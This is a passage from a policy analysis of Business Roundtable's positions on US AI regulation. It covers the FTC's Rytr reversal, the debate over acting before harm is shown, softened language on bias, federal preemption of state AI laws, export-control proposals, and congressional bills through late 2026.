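The Roundtable got what it wanted, but probably not because of its letter. The AI Action Plan had already directed the FTC to review its past orders, and Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented in the case in 2024, was by then the FTC's chairman. The FTC no longer banned this tool, but it still policed fake reviews. About half an hour after announcing the decision, it said it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule on consumer reviews, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

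### Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

The Rytr case is a good argument for waiting. Ferguson wrote in his dissent that the FTC's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers, since anyone could use those to produce a false advertisement. People can imagine a misuse for almost any tool, so a regulator who acts on possibility alone has no obvious limit. Rules written before there is much evidence may also target the wrong problem and delay useful products, and they can last a long time. The Roundtable observed in 2020 that agencies "very rarely" review their old rules, and SR 11-7 stayed in force for fifteen years.

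Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating is much more dangerous when the first harm could be a disaster. A website can delete a fake review, but an AI-assisted attack on the power grid could hurt many people before any agency responded, and nobody can recall a model that thieves have copied. Writing a regulation often takes years, so an agency that starts after the first attack may not finish before the next one. Waiting also gives developers a reason to test less. Much of the evidence about a new model comes from its developer's own tests, so a developer that tests less may face fewer rules.

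The amount of proof a regulator needs should depend on how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could undo it. The Roundtable's wording leaves some room for this, because a risk can be demonstrable before it has caused harm, for example when a model breaks into a realistic test network. The frontier-model disclosures that the Roundtable supports could supply such evidence, but it has not explained whether test results would be enough to justify a rule.

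Business Roundtable's reaction to a 2026 executive order suggests that it might support government action on AI risks that have not yet been demonstrated, at least for cyberattacks. After President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Bolten called the order "an important step forward in protecting critical infrastructure" in a Business Roundtable statement. He cited AI capabilities that were becoming "increasingly sophisticated", not an attack that had already happened. He also welcomed support for "the safe deployment of advanced models", which concerns the models themselves and not only their uses.

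In his three-sentence press statement, Bolten did not discuss any particular provision, so the statement is weak evidence of what binding rules the Roundtable would accept. The Roundtable's members also have a direct interest, because they include banks and communications companies, which would be among the victims of an attack on critical infrastructure.

### The change in wording on bias

In the fairness section of its 2020 letter to OMB, Business Roundtable wrote that the government "can and must play a greater role" in research on detecting and reducing bias. It recognised that bias can come from designers, data or the algorithm itself, but objected most clearly to intentional discrimination.

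Bias was even more prominent in July 2023, when OSTP asked directly about underserved communities and algorithmic discrimination. Business Roundtable recommended careful data collection, explanations that let people check for unfair bias, and safeguards for systems that make important decisions about individuals. It added that AI could reduce human bias. Where good practice was unclear, it wanted the government to issue guidance before imposing requirements.

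By March 2025, Business Roundtable mentioned bias only in passing, describing government datasets as valuable for "conducting research, testing, reducing bias and producing better AI models". In October it changed the sentence to say they were valuable for "conducting research, testing and advancing AI models that better serve the public". The October letter does not mention bias at all, although it still describes government data as "more representative of diverse populations".

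The agencies' questions explain much of the change, since OSTP asked about discrimination in 2023 and about obstacles to AI in 2025. They do not explain why the Roundtable removed two words from a sentence it otherwise largely reused. The Roundtable may have been adapting its language to the administration, since the AI Action Plan, with its instruction to cut the diversity references from the AI RMF, came out between the two letters. But the edit is small, and neither 2025 letter withdraws the earlier recommendations. The Roundtable had also discussed bias with the first Trump administration, in its 2020 letter.

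## Federal preemption and the AI Action Plan

Business Roundtable wrote its eight criteria for federal rules, and it asks for federal law to displace many state AI laws. This is called preemption, which the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defines as the ability of federal law to supersede state rules on certain issues. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law.

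Preemption can take several forms. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report serious accidents within ten days. If that law were a floor, California could still demand a report within three days, but if it were a ceiling, California could not. A moratorium would stop California from enforcing its own rule for some years, even if Congress had written none to replace it. Only a ceiling gives companies a single set of rules, since a floor leaves stricter state laws in force and a moratorium may leave no rules at all.

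Congress can write preemption into a statute, or a court may find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or enters a field that Congress has reserved for itself. An agency can preempt state law only through binding rules, and only where Congress has given it the authority, so voluntary guidance such as the AI RMF does not preempt state law. Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) explains that a president cannot simply override state laws and has to use other means. For example, the Justice Department can sue a state, and agencies can attach conditions to federal money if Congress allows it.

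### From privacy law to AI

In July 2023, Business Roundtable asked OSTP for preemption only in consumer privacy. It wanted one national privacy law, and argued that complying with many different laws took time and money away from companies' work on AI governance.

In its March 2025 letter on the AI Action Plan, Business Roundtable called for federal AI legislation "with strong preemption" that would protect consumers and give businesses certainty. Such a law would take away some of the states' power to regulate AI and replace state rules with federal ones.

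In October, Business Roundtable wrote that it "strongly supports broad federal preemption of state laws related to AI", but that preemption did not require a comprehensive AI law. It said targeted guardrails would be enough, adopted through "a collection of legislative, regulatory and executive actions". It suggested, for example, a ban on knowingly deceiving the public with a copy of someone's face or voice.

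The Roundtable is right that Congress can preempt state AI laws without regulating AI comprehensively, since a one-page statute could do it. But preemption does require an act of Congress, either one that displaces the state laws itself or one that lets an agency do so. If Congress legislated only on deceptive copies of people, state laws on hiring software and frontier models would survive, and no executive action could remove them. The Roundtable named no existing statute that gives an agency the necessary power. It also sent its request to OSTP, which cannot preempt state laws and had asked about federal rules, not state ones.

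The letter is also unclear about which state laws the Roundtable wants preempted. "State laws related to AI" could include a general discrimination law applied to hiring software. Elsewhere the Roundtable refers to "AI-specific state laws" and to preempting "certain state regulations", phrases that would exclude that discrimination law.

The Roundtable said a federal approach should "consider" existing state rules for industries that states regulate, such as insurance, and those industries' need for specific guidance. This wording does not make clear whether state rules on insurers' use of AI would remain in force or only influence the federal ones. The Roundtable's members include insurers, which have built their compliance around state regulators. State insurance law already has some protection from preemption under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which generally prevents a federal law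 from overriding it unless the federal law specifically concerns insurance.

### Would one rulebook be better?

The Roundtable argues that differing state laws raise companies' costs, which slows the development and adoption of AI. Companies want to offer the same product to all their American customers, so a law in California or Colorado also affects people elsewhere. A single federal approach would therefore help the whole country.

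Differing state laws plausibly raise costs. As evidence, the Roundtable cites its members' experience with state privacy laws, but it gives no figures. The extra cost depends on how much the laws differ. Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared frontier AI bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that all three would require major developers to publish protocols on risk and security. The details varied, but a developer could probably write one document and adapt it for each state.

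It is harder to show that the costs slow adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. So about 94% of the estimated saving depends on the disputed effect. Another reason for doubt is that some state laws may increase people's trust in AI, which the Roundtable itself has argued since 2022 is necessary for adoption.

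Opponents of preemption mostly object that people would lose protections. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) argued in an advocacy letter that states were filling gaps in federal protection and that preemption would invalidate key laws on "high impact" AI. Five organisations of state and local officials, including the National Conference of State Legislatures and the U.S. Conference of Mayors, defended the states' work in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order* (2025). They pointed to bipartisan laws that protect children, support workers and promote mental health. These officials also have a personal interest in opposing preemption, because it would reduce their power.

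This objection is fairly weak against a federal law that protects people as well as the state laws it replaces, which is roughly what the Roundtable proposed in March 2025. It is much stronger against the October position, which could replace state protections with only a few targeted guardrails.

States can also try different rules and drop those that fail. Colorado had already repealed its landmark law on algorithmic discrimination when the Trump administration criticised it in a July 2026 proposal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). If Congress had passed the same rule nationwide, everyone would have had to wait for Congress to repeal it.

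The Roundtable's point about uniform products supports a better argument for preemption than the one about cost. If companies build one product for the whole country, a large state with strict rules effectively governs people who cannot vote there. That is a good reason for Congress to make the rules for frontier models, which developers release nationally, but a poor reason to stop a state from deciding how its own schools and employers may use AI.

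Some supporters of preemption want it to be temporary. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organisations asked Congress to preempt certain AI-specific state laws while it develops a lasting framework. An expiry date would limit the harm if Congress never finished the framework. However, companies would have less reason to support a federal law while no state law bound them either.

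### The bill counts

The Roundtable's main evidence of a patchwork is the number of state bills, which it takes from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In March 2025 the Roundtable cited over 700 AI-related bills in 47 states, which it said was the same number as in all of 2024. In October it cited over 1,100 in 50 states, which it called "nearly double" the 2024 number.

These comparisons are inconsistent. If states introduced about 700 bills in 2024, 1,100 is only about 1.6 times as many. For 1,100 to be nearly double, the 2024 total would have to be about 600 or lower. MultiState may have revised its 2024 figure or changed what it counted, but the Roundtable gave no explanation.

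The 2025 totals are believable. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* reported more than 781 pending bills after OpenAI made its own preemption request, and CCIA later counted 1,134 for 2025.

Companies have to comply only with bills that become law, although they may spend money tracking and lobbying on the rest. States enacted 131 of the 1,134 bills in CCIA's count, or about one in nine. The problem may be smaller than even this number suggests, because an AI-related law might only set up a study group or restrict a state's own agencies. A count of the laws that give the same company conflicting duties would be much more useful, but the Roundtable has not provided one.

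### The other requests of March 2025

Preemption takes up one paragraph of the March letter. In much of the rest, Business Roundtable asked the government to supply things AI companies need. It wanted agencies to publish more of their valuable unclassified datasets, and it wanted the government to partner with industry to give more organisations access to computing power. It compared this to the free anti-malware services the government had already helped to provide.

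For data centres, Business Roundtable asked for faster environmental reviews, early feedback on whether an application was complete, and online processing. In October it added that the median environmental impact statement for a major project took about 26 months, down from nearly four years in 2018. It also supported federal funding for research, especially basic research, and suggested that government laboratories steer work towards neglected areas such as AI for cybersecurity. On training, it asked for changes to the workforce system to support employers' needs, but wrote more about what its members already did, such as running apprenticeships and hiring people for skills instead of degrees.

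The Roundtable's most unusual request concerned export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. It proposed a standing Export Control Advisory Board of private-sector members with security clearances. Officials could tell the board the secret reasons for a planned control, and the board could tell them what the control would cost American companies. For instance, officials might want to restrict a chip because a foreign army was using it. A board member might know that a foreign company already sold an equivalent, so the control would hurt American firms without depriving the army of chips.

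The danger is that a board member's own company might make the chip. Board members would hear about controls before their competitors, and outsiders could not check classified advice. The Roundtable did not propose any rules on conflicts of interest.

Business Roundtable also asked the Commerce Department to study the economic effects of new export controls, give companies more time to adjust, and press allies to adopt comparable controls. It wanted Commerce to invite public comment before issuing new controls, which the department had not done for the AI diffusion rule.

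### Comparison with the AI Action Plan

Center Forward (2026), a policy group, describes the three pillars of the AI Action Plan as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading international diplomacy and security. Most of the Roundtable's requests have some counterpart in the plan.

| Request in March 2025 | AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Federal AI law with strong preemption | No such law; agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds |
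| More government datasets | New scientific datasets and secure access to restricted federal data |
| Wider access to computing power | Support for a national pool of computing power for researchers |
| Faster permits for data centres | New exclusions from environmental review and more fast-track permitting |
| Federal funding for research | Investment in basic AI science and a new national research plan |
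| Workforce training | AI skills, apprenticeships and retraining |
| Export-control board with cleared industry members | No such board; tighter enforcement of chip controls |
| Comparable export controls by allies | Pressure on allies to adopt them |

The AI Action Plan fell well short of what the Roundtable wanted on state laws. Under the plan, AI-related federal money should not go to "states with burdensome AI regulations", but the federal government should also not interfere with prudent state laws. Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, quotes the phrase about burdensome regulations as a sign of the administration's priorities.

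The matches in the table are weak evidence that the Roundtable influenced the plan. The RFI drew 10,068 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent one of them, and OpenAI had also urged the government to preempt state AI laws. Three months after the plan came out, Richards (2025) wrote to OSTP that the Chamber "strongly supports" it, so the Roundtable was not the only business group to get much of what it wanted.

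The administration may even have influenced the Roundtable's letter. The RFI said the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so everyone who replied knew what the administration was looking for. Officials could also have copied from the letter without crediting the Roundtable, which had agreed that the government could reuse the text without attribution. If the plan had included a request that few others were likely to make, that would be better evidence of the Roundtable's influence. The best candidate is the cleared export-control board, which the plan left out.

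### State AI laws and Washington since 2025

Congress had already rejected one form of preemption before the plan came out. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Center for American Progress blames the failure on procedural problems and serious drafting flaws, including vague language that made the moratorium broader than its backers claimed.

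President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. Simon, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, warned that the order raised complex constitutional issues. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) had released a letter two weeks earlier objecting that such conditions would punish communities for wanting reasonable safeguards and would delay broadband projects. Jordan Crenshaw, who supported the order, wrote in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) that Congress had to act to make the policy permanent.

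A Minnesota case shows how slow it can be to remove state laws through the courts. The AI company xAI sued over the state's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, and the Justice Department backed xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September 2026 the judge declined to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Its case is about free speech, so even a victory would not establish that federal law preempts state AI laws.

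On 20 March 2026, the White House issued a four-page legislative framework asking Congress for a national standard. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes the framework's request that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". States would keep their zoning laws and could still enforce laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers. The exception for consumer protection could save many of the laws the Roundtable dislikes, depending on how Congress defined the term.

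Business Roundtable welcomed the framework in an undated press statement. Kristen Silverberg, its president and chief operating officer, said that a federal AI law avoiding "a patchwork of state rules" would give businesses certainty, and offered to work on bipartisan legislation. This position is closer to what the Roundtable requested in March 2025 than to the mix of actions it proposed that October. Silverberg did not say whether the Roundtable accepted the exceptions.

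Congress has since moved away from a federal ceiling on state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

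The two representatives narrowed the preemption in their next bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have stopped states from imposing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on these developers, while mostly leaving states free to regulate how people use AI.

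Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft would have given the Roundtable preemption, but only alongside the kind of model rules its criteria reject.

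On 19 November, Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would become a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious frontier AI bills as of 4 December: Trahan's revised bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of them would preempt stronger state laws. Democrats will take control of the House in January, which probably makes strong preemption harder to pass than it was when the Roundtable first asked for it.
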